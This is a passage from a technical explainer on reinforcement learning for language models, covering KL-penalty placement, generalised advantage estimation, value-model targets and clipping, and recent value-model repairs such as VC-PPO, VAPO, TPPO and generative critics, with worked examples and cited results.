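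All of this assumes fresh samples, which PPO has only at the first gradient step on each batch. A penalty in the reward is part of the advantage, so PPO's probability ratio and clipping apply to it. A penalty in the loss needs its own correction, which Liu and colleagues say implementations commonly omit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, set out to find the weighting that each variant needs for an exact gradient. However, when clipping removes a token's gradient, it also removes the effect of a penalty in the reward, while a penalty in the loss continues to act.

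When the penalty is part of the reward, normalisation rescales it together with the score, so their relative weights stay the same. GRPO divides each prompt's scores by their standard deviation but does not rescale the penalty. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 0.5, this doubles them, so the same $\beta$ gives the penalty half as much weight relative to the scores as it would for a prompt with a standard deviation of 1.

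### What happens in training

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested four of the combinations on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with values of $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every value. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable at several values. Training was stable with the other two combinations, and k1 in the reward gave better final models than k3 in the loss. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model at $\beta=0.05$, the average relative improvement was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, the improvements were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions.

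In a smaller test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model at $\beta=0.5$, Liu and colleagues found that using k1 in the loss was nearly indistinguishable from having no penalty. Both this result and the instability fit the theory, since zero-mean noise can be harmless or harmful depending on how much noise training tolerates. Using k2 in the loss kept the policy closer to the reference model than using k3 did, and the rewards varied less.

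The choice between k3 and either k1 or k2 matters less when the policy stays close to the reference model. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with $\beta=0.001$ and found about the same trade-off between reward and divergence with the correct gradient as with k3 in the loss. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to match a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. The correct gradient reduced the divergence, while k3 barely did. Gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced it faster still.

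These experiments indirectly support the usual PPO practice of putting k1 in the reward. Shah and colleagues and Liu and colleagues trained without a value model, so they did not test how well PPO works when it has to predict future penalties for drift. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, call PPO's treatment of the penalty ad hoc and derive an alternative directly from the penalised objective. On summarisation and dialogue, the alternative optimised that objective about as well as PPO, so the ad hoc treatment does not seem to hurt PPO much by that measure, though a language model acting as judge preferred the alternative's responses.

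### Fixed and adaptive $\beta$

With a fixed $\beta$, the optimum is also fixed, but nobody knows in advance how much divergence the policy will need to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore also used an adaptive $\beta$ that keeps the divergence near a chosen target. After each batch they compute the relative error

$$e=\text{clip}\Big(\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}-D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big)$$

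and multiply $\beta$ by $1+0.1e$. If the target is 10 and the measured divergence is 15, the error of 0.5 clips to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%. It would take about 35 such batches to double.

The adaptive version makes the scale of the reward model's scores much less important, because $\beta$ grows until the divergence reaches its target. However, this changes the objective during training, so the penalty for future drift, which the value model has to predict, changes even if the policy stays the same. This is probably a minor problem because $\beta$ adjusts slowly. The adaptive version also replaces one unknown number, $\beta$, with another, the target, since the best amount of divergence depends on how reliable the reward model is.

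### Over-optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as the divergence grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. Its judgements on pairs of responses served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, and PPO then trained policies against the proxies. The true score, meaning the one from the large model, first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true score followed

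$$R_{\text{true}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$, so their peak came later and was higher. The size of the policy hardly affected where the peak was. More comparisons helped, although below about 2,000 of them the proxies were barely better than chance.

In a comparison of several values of $\beta$, the KL penalty did not raise this curve. At a given divergence, it gave the policy a higher proxy score but the same true score. Training settled at a smaller divergence, much as if it had been stopped early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the settings, and they tested it with only one size of policy and reward model. The result is consistent with the algebra, which shows that the reweighted reference model has the highest *proxy* reward for its divergence but does not cover the true reward.

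Early stopping can still be useful, and a penalty provides it without anyone watching the run. But someone has to choose $\beta$ so that training stops near the peak, and the proxy score does not show where the peak is.

The curve also appears in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true score. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not remove the decline. However, divergence is a poor measure for comparing different methods. Picking the best of $n$ responses from the reference model has a divergence of only $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 10 for $n=60{,}000$, and Gao and colleagues found that PPO needed far more divergence for a similar gain.

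### Heavy-tailed errors

The penalty limits divergence, and whether this also limits the damage from a faulty reward depends on how often the reward model makes extreme mistakes. Suppose a policy copies the reference model 99.9% of the time and otherwise writes a response from a rare set that scores a million. If the reference model produces such responses with probability $q$, the divergence is about

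$$0.001\times\log\frac{0.001}{q}.$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $x$ is $1/x^2$, so that $q=10^{-12}$. This tail is heavy, meaning that it shrinks more slowly than any exponential. The average reward then rises by about 1,000 for a divergence of about 0.02. If the chance is instead $e^{-x}$, the same gain requires a divergence of almost 1,000. In the heavy-tailed case, no ordinary value of $\beta$ stops the policy from shifting towards the extreme scores. If those scores are errors, the policy gains a large reward from them while 99.9% of its responses stay the same.

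Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward with very little divergence from the reference model and no improvement in true quality. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty improves true quality. They also measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error, so this failure may matter more for other sources of reward than for current RLHF.

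Gao and colleagues work out that true quality should keep rising with the proxy score if true quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent of it and either normal or bounded. They measured a decline in true quality, so at least one of those assumptions must fail. The noise may have heavy tails, or the errors may depend on the text, for example because the reward model overrates a particular style and the policy learns to write in it.

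### Training on checkable answers

Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common as training has moved from learned rewards to answers that a program can check, and that many reasoning set-ups switch them off. One reason is that a program comparing a final answer with the correct one makes few mistakes for the policy to exploit, so training has less need to stop early. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to keep a reference model in memory or run it on every response.

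A strong penalty can also prevent learning. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. For a problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts, this gives a success rate of 96% at $\beta=0.1$ but only 0.7% at $\beta=0.5$. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, lower values of $\beta$ gave better results with both stable combinations. Liu and colleagues note that DAPO, a training method for reasoning models, omits the penalty to improve performance.

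The penalty still has two advantages in this setting. The policy that maximises the penalised reward keeps the relative probabilities of different correct responses the same as in the reference model, whereas without the penalty, a policy that always writes the same correct solution scores as well as one that can write several. The penalty can also stabilise training when the responses come from an outdated policy. Large training runs often generate text and update the model in parallel, so the policy may be many updates ahead of the version that wrote the batch. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with responses up to 5, 10 or 20 updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, but a small coefficient of 0.005 kept it stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss.

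A compromise is to keep the penalty and occasionally replace the reference model with the current policy. Liu and colleagues describe a method for long training runs, ProRL, that does this with k2 in the loss. If training reached its optimum before each replacement, the policy would be the original model reweighted by $e^{R/\beta}$ after the first round, $e^{2R/\beta}$ after the second, and so on. Ten rounds at $\beta=0.1$ would then have the same optimum as a single round at 0.01, although the policy would approach it in smaller steps.

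## How the value model spreads one final reward over the tokens

PPO turns the one final score into an advantage for each token by tracking how the value model's predictions change along the response. If the prediction rises when the policy writes a token, PPO treats the rise as evidence that the token was a good choice.

### TD errors and their weighted sum

The temporal-difference (TD) error of a token is the change in the prediction plus any reward that arrives with the token:

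$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

This is the formula for the advantage, with the value model's predictions in place of the true values. The state $s_t$ is the text before token $t$, and the value after the last token is zero. In the Canberra example, a value model that predicts 0.2 before "It" and −1 afterwards gives "It" a TD error of −1.2, which is its true advantage. If the prediction instead stays at 0.2 until the response ends, despite the mistake, "It" has a TD error of zero and the end marker has a TD error of −1.2.

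To rely less on the next prediction, one can count the actual rewards over $n$ tokens and use a prediction only for what comes after them:

$$\hat A_t^{(n)}=r_t+\gamma r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}r_{t+n-1}+\gamma^n V(s_{t+n})-V(s_t).$$

Using a prediction in place of later rewards is called bootstrapping. This estimate is also the discounted sum of $n$ TD errors, $\delta_t+\gamma\delta_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{n-1}\delta_{t+n-1}$, because each intermediate prediction appears in two neighbouring TD errors with opposite signs and cancels.

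Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) avoids having to choose $n$. Two years before PPO, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, averaged the estimates for all $n$, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

$$\hat A_t=(1-\lambda)\big(\hat A_t^{(1)}+\lambda\hat A_t^{(2)}+\lambda^2\hat A_t^{(3)}+\cdots\big).$$

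The TD error $l$ tokens ahead appears in every estimate with $n>l$, always multiplied by $\gamma^l$. The weights of those estimates add up to $(1-\lambda)(\lambda^l+\lambda^{l+1}+\cdots)=\lambda^l$, so the average simplifies to

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

A program computes the advantage estimates in one pass from the last token to the first, using $\hat A_t=\delta_t+\gamma\lambda\hat A_{t+1}$. In conversations with several turns, NVIDIA's library carries the running sum unchanged across tokens that the policy did not generate.

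At $\lambda=0$ only the token's own TD error remains. At $\lambda=1$ with $\gamma=1$, all the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the return minus the current prediction, $G_t-V(s_t)$. Two neighbouring tokens then differ by

$$\hat A_t-\hat A_{t+1}=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

At $\lambda=1$, if no reward arrives between two adjacent tokens, their advantages differ by the change in the predicted value. For example, if the prediction rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the policy writes a token, that token's advantage is 0.3 higher than the next token's. So even at $\lambda=1$, the value model determines how the tokens of one response rank against each other, while the return raises or lowers all their advantages by the same amount.

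The same holds for two points further apart. *TPPO* (2026) estimates the true values at two points by sampling continuations from each. If the true value rises between them but the value model's prediction falls, the two advantages are in the wrong order. The test does not show which tokens between the two points have advantages with the wrong sign.

### One reward on sixty tokens

For example, a response might have three sentences of 20 tokens each and earn a reward of +1 on token 60, with zero drift penalty. If the value model predicts zero everywhere, the only nonzero TD error is 1, at token 60, and the advantage at token $t$ is $\lambda^{60-t}$.

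| | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.95$ | $\lambda=0.99$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Token 20 (end of first sentence) | 0 | 0.13 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Token 40 (end of second sentence) | 0 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Token 60 (end of third sentence) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It is realistic for a value model to start by predicting zero everywhere. Hugging Face found that OpenAI's 2019 code set the weights and bias of the value output to zero, so every prediction in the first batch was zero. This did less harm than it would with longer responses, because the responses had only 24 tokens. At $\lambda=0.95$, the first token still receives 31% of the reward.

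In a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens with one reward at the end, the first token's share of the reward at $\lambda=0.95$ is about $10^{-223}$, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Only the last 90 tokens receive at least 1% of the reward, compared with about the last 460 at $\lambda=0.99$. For the first token to receive half the reward, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.99993.

NVIDIA's library can raise $\lambda$ with the length $L$ of the response, using $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$. With its example setting of $\alpha=0.05$, $\lambda$ is 0.998 for a 10,000-token response. The first token still receives about two billionths of the reward directly, so any other credit must come from changes in the value model's predictions.

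### What a good value model adds

Suppose now that a correct response earns 1 and a wrong one 0, that the policy is right half the time, and that its choice at token 10 settles the matter. The true value is 0.5 up to that choice, and 1 or 0 afterwards. Compare a perfect value model with one that always predicts 0.5. For a correct response, they give these advantages:

| Value model | $\lambda$ | Token 1 | Token 10 | Token 30 | Token 60 |
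|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first row shows the true advantages. A perfect value model puts all the credit on token 10 as soon as the policy writes it, however far away the reward is, so a small $\lambda$ does no harm. Schulman and colleagues describe this as reward shaping: the TD errors act as new rewards that arrive sooner than the original one, and $\lambda$ discounts them.

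With the constant value model, the decisive token gets an advantage of 0.04 instead of 0.5 when $\lambda=0.95$, and zero when $\lambda=0$. Because the predictions never change, $\lambda$ acts exactly like a discount on the final reward, and tokens early in the response get almost no credit. A small $\lambda$ is therefore harmless only if the value model is good.

### Bias and variance

Bias is the part of the error that sampling more responses does not remove, while variance is noise that averages out. In the example, the 0.04 for token 10 is a bias because every correct response gives the same figure. The 0.32 for token 1 under the perfect value model is noise because wrong responses give token 1 an advantage of −0.32, and the two cancel.

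At $\lambda=1$, the average gradient is correct whatever the value model predicts, even in the last row of the table, where tokens 30 and 60 receive 0.5 despite contributing nothing. Any other token at the same point in the response would also have received 0.5, and raising all the alternatives equally has no effect on average because their probabilities must sum to 1. When $\lambda<1$, the estimate also includes predictions for states *after* the token. These depend on which token was sampled, so their errors do not cancel.

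Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) claim in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the policy can use an arbitrary value function at any $\lambda$ without adding bias. Their derivation removes only the prediction before the token and leaves the later ones in place. The claim therefore holds when $\lambda=1$ or the later predictions are accurate, but not in general; the constant value model is a counterexample.

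Schulman and colleagues consider bias worse than variance because it can make training settle on a poor policy no matter how much data one collects. Variance still matters when each sample takes a lot of time or compute to collect. For a reward of 0 or 1, the variance of the return is at most 0.25, however long the response is. But $\lambda=1$ passes the noise in the return to every token before the outcome is clear. If the decisive choice came at token 9,000, a perfect value model with $\lambda=1$ would give the 8,999 irrelevant tokens before it an advantage of 0.5 or −0.5, while $\lambda=0$ would give them all zero.

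In *Lecture 3* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists $\lambda=0$ as having the lowest variance and the highest bias, and 0.95 as the typical compromise for language models. He adds that this ranking assumes an accurate value model, and that even estimates at low $\lambda$ are unreliable if the value model is poorly trained.

Yuan and colleagues point out that the custom of setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 comes from simulated robots and Atari games. Rewards in those tasks build up over an episode, so returns vary a lot. For a simulated walking biped, Schulman and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda$ between 0.96 and 0.99. When the robot had to stand up from the floor, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. If every time step has a reward, even a short horizon contains real rewards, but in a response with one final score, a short horizon usually contains only predictions. Even so, after improving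 the value model, Yuan and colleagues got better results on competition mathematics with a policy $\lambda$ of 0.95 or 0.99 than with 1.

### Why gamma is normally 1

The discount factor $\gamma$ appears next to $\lambda$ in the GAE formula, but $\gamma$ also changes what the value model has to predict. Schulman and colleagues show that $\gamma<1$ biases the gradient even with a perfect value model, whereas $\lambda<1$ biases it only when the value model is inaccurate.

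For text, the bias would be a preference about length. At $\gamma=0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.55 at the first token of a 60-token response and 0.75 at the first token of a 30-token response. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025) explain in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* that setting $\gamma$ to 1 is meant to avoid penalising long responses relative to short ones. With negative rewards, the preference would reverse. A final reward of −1 is worth −0.55 at the first token of the 60-token response and −0.75 at the first token of the 30-token one, so the policy could improve its return by padding bad answers.

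### The value model's training target

The value model learns by regression. For each position in the batch, training reduces the squared error

$$\tfrac12\big(V_\phi(s_t)-V_t^{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

where $\phi$ stands for the value model's parameters. The simplest target is the observed return $G_t$, including the drift penalties. The other common target adds the GAE advantage to the old prediction:

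$$V_t^{\text{target}}=V_{\text{old}}(s_t)+\hat A_t.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the two targets are identical. When $\lambda<1$, the second partly consists of the value model's own predictions, so $\lambda$ affects both how the value model learns and how PPO assigns credit.

Suppose every response in the three-sentence example earns 1, the value model initially predicts zero everywhere, and it fits its targets perfectly in each round. The correct prediction is then 1 at every position. At $\lambda=0.95$, the target before the first token is 0.05 in the first round, 0.20 in the second, 0.43 in the third and 0.66 in the fourth. The value model's predictions improve first near the end of the response, and those predictions then raise the targets for earlier tokens.

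The delay grows with the length of the trace. Under the same assumptions, information about the reward moves back about $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens per round, or 20 at $\lambda=0.95$, so the target at the first token of a 10,000-token trace would take about 500 rounds to reach half the reward. At $\lambda=0$, the information would move back only one token per round. Real training could be faster, because learning to predict better at one position often improves a neural network's predictions at others. It could also be slower, because a few gradient steps do not fit the targets perfectly and the policy changes in the meantime.

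With $\lambda=1$ for the targets, the first position has the correct target from the first round. Yuan and colleagues also expect this to be more stable, because the value model regresses on fixed observations, whereas at a lower $\lambda$ its errors feed into its next targets. They argue that regression tolerates the extra noise from $\lambda=1$ better than the policy update does. NVIDIA's library accordingly allows a separate $\lambda$ for the value targets, although its default configuration uses 0.95 for both. Schulman and colleagues noticed no difference between the two kinds of target in their 2015 robot experiments, but those tasks did not have a single reward at the end.

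Bootstrapped targets can also make a value model look more accurate than it is. NVIDIA's library reports the explained variance, $1-\text{Var}(\text{target}-V)/\text{Var}(\text{target})$, and describes values near 1 as a sign of accurate predictions. At $\lambda=0$, the target for most tokens is the prediction one token later. A value model whose predictions differ between responses but barely change within each one would then score close to 1, even if its predictions were unrelated to response quality.

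The program must compute the advantages before it updates the value model. Schulman and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the value model overfits the batch until every TD error is zero, which would leave the policy with no gradient. NVIDIA's library updates the value model before the policy in each step, but this is safe because it has already computed and stored the advantages.

### Clipping the value update

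Many implementations also clip the value update. NVIDIA gives the loss as

$$\tfrac12\max\big((V_\phi-V^{\text{target}})^2,\ (V_{\text{clip}}-V^{\text{target}})^2\big),$$

where $V_{\text{clip}}$ is the new prediction, limited to within $\epsilon_v$ of the old one. Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 1 and $\epsilon_v=0.2$. Once the new prediction passes 0.2, the clipped error is larger than the unclipped one. It is also constant, so the gradient vanishes. As with the policy's clip, a prediction that has moved the wrong way keeps its gradient.

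Unlike the policy's clipping range, $\epsilon_v$ depends on the scale of the rewards. Hugging Face's reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work used 0.2 and included a sample response that scored 4.5. If clipping strictly limited each round's change to 0.2, a prediction would need at least 23 rounds to move from 0 to 4.5, but one large step can overshoot the limit, as it can for the policy. NVIDIA's library disables value clipping by default, but its example configuration uses 0.2 with rewards rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

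### Network and starting weights

The value model can be a small output layer on top of the policy network, as in OpenAI's 2019 code, or a separate network. When the two share parameters, they need a joint objective. In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues subtract the value loss, multiplied by a coefficient $c_1$, from the clipped policy objective, and optionally add an entropy bonus. If $c_1$ is too large, training the shared parameters to predict returns can interfere with learning the policy. Their robot experiments used separate networks, which makes $c_1$ irrelevant. NVIDIA's library also trains a separate value model, with the same architecture as the policy and a typically higher learning rate.

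Hugging Face reports that initialising the value model with the reward model's weights, as is customary, can greatly improve the first updates to the policy. But reward models train only on the score at the end marker, so their training doesn't make the outputs at earlier tokens meaningful. Hugging Face found that those outputs were almost always negative. In one example, the output was −4.87 after the first token, 0.24 just before the end marker and 0.65, the response's actual score, at the end marker.

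If these outputs serve as value predictions at $\lambda=1$, the second token's advantage is 0.65 + 4.87 = 5.52, while the end marker's is 0.65 − 0.24 = 0.41. The early tokens get large advantages only because the predictions there are far too low. At $\lambda=1$ this error adds noise without biasing the average gradient, but at $\lambda=0.95$ it can also bias the gradient. Yuan and colleagues attribute a collapse in response length to this initial bias in the value model, and they train the value model on its own before the policy starts to learn.

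## How accurate value models are, and how they are repaired

Sampling many continuations from a point in a response gives an estimate of the true value there. Doing this throughout training, as VinePPO does instead of using a value model, takes a lot of compute. Doing it occasionally to check a value model is practical, and ordinary value models have been inaccurate when checked this way.

### Checking predictions against sampled continuations

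*TPPO* ran this check during PPO training on mathematics problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. At five points in training, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 64 problems. The researchers cut every response at nine places, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 continuations from each cut. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value at a cut is the probability that the policy goes on to answer correctly. They then checked whether this probability and the value model's prediction moved in the same direction between each pair of neighbouring cuts.

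The value model's prediction and the estimated chance of success moved in the same direction 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, when guessing would give 50%. In one response, the policy wrongly claimed that x = 0 was an equation's only solution. The estimated chance of success was 0.99 lower after the claim than before it, while the value model's prediction was 0.04 higher.

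The check is noisy. When the policy succeeds about half the time, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.06, so even a perfect value model would often disagree with the estimated direction of a small change. But noise does not explain the whole failure. In a separate test on responses from a fixed policy, the researchers counted only changes that exceeded their standard error, and an ordinary value model still got only 51.2% of the directions right.

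The decline during training is harder to interpret. The test leaves out pairs of cuts with identical estimates, which mostly occur when the policy always succeeds or always fails from both cuts. The share of usable pairs in the PPO run fell from 67.5% to 48.6%, so the later figure covers a different and possibly harder set of cases.

The main reason to use a value model in PPO is to identify which parts of a response were better than others, and a value model this inaccurate cannot do that.

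### Starting from a reward model

Value models can do the most damage at the start of training. Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, initialising the value model from a reward model and setting $\lambda=0.95$, both common choices. Responses soon became much shorter and accuracy fell. A program checked the answers, so the reward itself is unlikely to have favoured short responses.

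Yuan and colleagues attribute the shortening to large positive advantages on early tokens. These arise when a reward model's scores, which are low for unfinished text, are used as value predictions. This explanation is incomplete, because giving every possible token at a position the same bonus has no effect on average, so the shortening must come from differences between the possible tokens' advantages.

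Suppose the value model predicts −4 early in a response. The policy can stop there with a wrong answer and receive a reward of −1, or reason for another 1,000 tokens and receive +1. Along the longer path, the prediction rises evenly from −4 to +1, or by 0.005 per token.

| Policy's choice | Advantage at $\lambda=0.95$ | Advantage at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now with a wrong answer | 3 | 3 |
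| Continue to the correct answer | 0.1 | 5 |

The gap between the predicted and real reward closes at once if the policy stops, but only slowly if it continues. At $\lambda=0.95$, the first token gets credit for only about 20 tokens' worth of the rise. PPO would therefore teach the policy to stop early, even though the answer is wrong.

This is a second counterexample to Yuan and colleagues' claim that any value function leaves the policy gradient unbiased. The prediction of −4 before the choice is harmless, but the later predictions differ between the options, and at $\lambda=0.95$ they almost entirely replace the reward.

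Their first repair is to train the value model before the policy. They generate responses with a fixed policy and fit the value model to the observed returns until its loss levels off. The loss drops quickly at first, which they interpret as the predictions reaching the right range, and then more slowly as the value model learns which tokens help. Too much of this pretraining may cause overfitting. They report scores on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. After 100 steps of PPO, the scores were 20.6% with 50 pretraining steps, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150.

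Yuan and colleagues call the repaired algorithm value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) and report that it raised the AIME score from 5.6 to 49.0, but these two scores come from different context lengths. With 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO scored 5.6% and VC-PPO scored 41.9%, which is still a very large improvement. The higher VC-PPO score, listed as 48.8% in their results table, comes from a run with 16,000 tokens.

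### Separate and length-dependent lambdas

VC-PPO's second repair uses $\lambda=1$ for the value model's targets and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages. With the targets fixed at $\lambda=1$, the AIME score was 34.3% for a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9, 41.3% for 0.95, 41.9% for 0.99 and 29.4% for 1. The run listed as lacking separate lambdas also scored 29.4% and matches the run with a policy $\lambda$ of 1 on two further measures, so it probably used 1 for both. If so, the experiment shows the benefit of lowering the policy's $\lambda$, but not how much the $\lambda=1$ targets improve the value model.

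At $\lambda=0.95$, almost none of the final reward reaches the early tokens of a long response directly. The policy could hardly have learned so well unless the value model's predictions contained useful information. This is hard to reconcile with the near-chance accuracy in *TPPO*, though Yuan and colleagues used a larger model and pretrained the value model.

In *VAPO*, the same ByteDance group (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the response length $L$, using the rule $\lambda=1-1/(\alpha L)$. The weights that GAE gives to successive TD errors sum to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, so the rule sets this sum to a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the response length. NVIDIA's library also offers this rule.

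With their setting of $\alpha=0.05$, the estimate mostly uses TD errors from the next 5% of the response. A 400-token response has $\lambda=0.95$ and a 4,000-token response has $\lambda=0.995$. The rationale is that errors in bootstrapped predictions matter more in long responses and variance matters more in short ones. The first token's direct share of the final reward is still negligible at any length, so the method depends on an accurate value model.

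*VAPO* combines this rule with value pretraining, separate lambdas and four changes that do not concern the value model. The full method scored 60% on AIME 2024, and removing one component at a time gave these results.

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 60% |
| Without value pretraining | 11% |
| Without separate lambdas | 33% |
| Without length-dependent lambda | 45% |
| Without a higher upper clipping limit | 46% |
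| Averaging the loss by response instead of over tokens | 53% |
| Without extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| Without several responses per prompt | 55% |
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |

The three changes to value estimation had some of the largest effects. The effects are not additive, since the losses from removing each change total 123 points, more than twice the improvement from ordinary PPO to the full method. Each loss measures how much one change matters when all the others are in place.

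### Adding up changes in log-odds

*TPPO* proposes a different kind of value model. When the only reward is a final 0 or 1, the value is a probability of success, and Bayes' rule determines how it should change with each token:

$$\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}\times\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}.$$

Suppose half of the possible continuations succeed, and a certain token is three times as common in the successful ones. Writing this token raises the odds of success from 1 to 3 and the value from 0.5 to 0.75. In terms of logarithms, each token adds a number to the log-odds. The value model in *TPPO* therefore outputs one number $f_\phi(s_i)$ per position, adds them up and converts the total to a probability:

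$$\hat V_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\le t} f_\phi(s_i)\Big).$$

Training compares every $\hat V_t$ with the final outcome, using cross-entropy instead of squared error. Each number in the running sum affects all later predictions, so its gradient sums the errors from that position to the end of the response. An ordinary value model could represent the same predictions, because it also reads everything before the current position. The running sum only makes some patterns easier to learn. Training does not ensure that the individual numbers match the true log-ratios.

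To isolate the effect of the running sum, the researchers trained several value models on responses from the same fixed policy. Of the two trained with cross-entropy, the ordinary value model got the direction of change right 50.70% of the time and the new one 52.71%, with 95% confidence intervals that overlap slightly. Among changes larger than their standard error, the figures were 51.14% and 53.94%.

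The gains in task performance were much larger. Across seven mathematics tests, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored 41.6%, compared with 34.6% for PPO, and the 8-billion-parameter policy scored 45.9%, compared with 37.5%. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 73.1%, compared with 57.6% for PPO. Part of that gap arose because PPO lowered the model's score, which was 61.9% before training.

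The sign of a change is a crude measure, which may be why a two-point improvement in direction seems too small to explain such gains. It counts a change of 0.01 as much as one of 0.9, and it ignores the size of the prediction errors, which affects the noise in the policy gradient. On AIME responses, the new value model had a smaller average error at every position tested. The policy trained with it also had smaller gradients and lost entropy more slowly than PPO's, so more stable training could account for much of the improvement.

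Switching the loss from squared error to cross-entropy also improved the policy trained with an ordinary value model, though not to the level of the full method. The running sum with squared error deteriorated early in training. The two changes seem to work well only together, and testing the running sum alone does not fully explain the combined result.

*TPPO* also reports that the sign of the whole advantage agreed with the sampled estimate 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. This is weak evidence of better credit assignment. The advantage at $\lambda=1$ is the reward minus the prediction. The reward is 0 or 1, so any prediction strictly between 0 and 1 makes the advantage positive for a correct response and negative for a wrong one. The new value model always predicts within that range, while an ordinary one can predict 1.05 for a correct response,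 which makes the advantage $-0.05$ instead of positive.

The results therefore support the claim that this value model trains better policies, but they are weaker evidence that it does so by identifying good and bad steps. The method also relies on a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so it would need a new derivation for segment rewards or a reward model's continuous scores.

### A value model that reasons first

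An ordinary value model makes each prediction in one pass through a fixed number of layers. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) argues that this may not be enough computation. Theorists have constructed decision problems whose values, under a widely held assumption in complexity theory, take more sequential steps to compute than a transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform. A larger network of the same kind would not help much, but writing out intermediate steps would. The argument does not show that ordinary mathematics problems have value functions this hard to compute.

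Shan and colleagues froze a policy and trained value models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, ten times for each size. They checked the predictions against 16 continuations from each of 14,190 partial responses. The error of ordinary value models hardly fell with size and varied widely between runs. Value models that reasoned in text before predicting had lower errors at every size, and their errors fell as model size increased.

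Generative actor-critic (GenAC) splits a response at full stops and line breaks into segments of about 120 tokens and, like segmental advantage estimation, treats each segment as one action. The critic is a language model. Given the problem and the partial solution, it generates about 300 tokens of reasoning and then a score from 0 to 10, which is divided by 10 to give the value prediction $\hat v$. The critic is trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of $1-(R-\hat v)^2$, where $R$ is 1 if the policy's final answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

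The critic's prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate. General mathematical ability is not enough to predict a value, because the value depends on which policy will finish the solution. GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129 with this information about the policy and 0.164 without it, while the trained 8-billion-parameter critic reached 0.051.

In another test, the value models had to pick the best of several candidate segments for the same problem.

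| Candidates | Chance | Ordinary value model | GenAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

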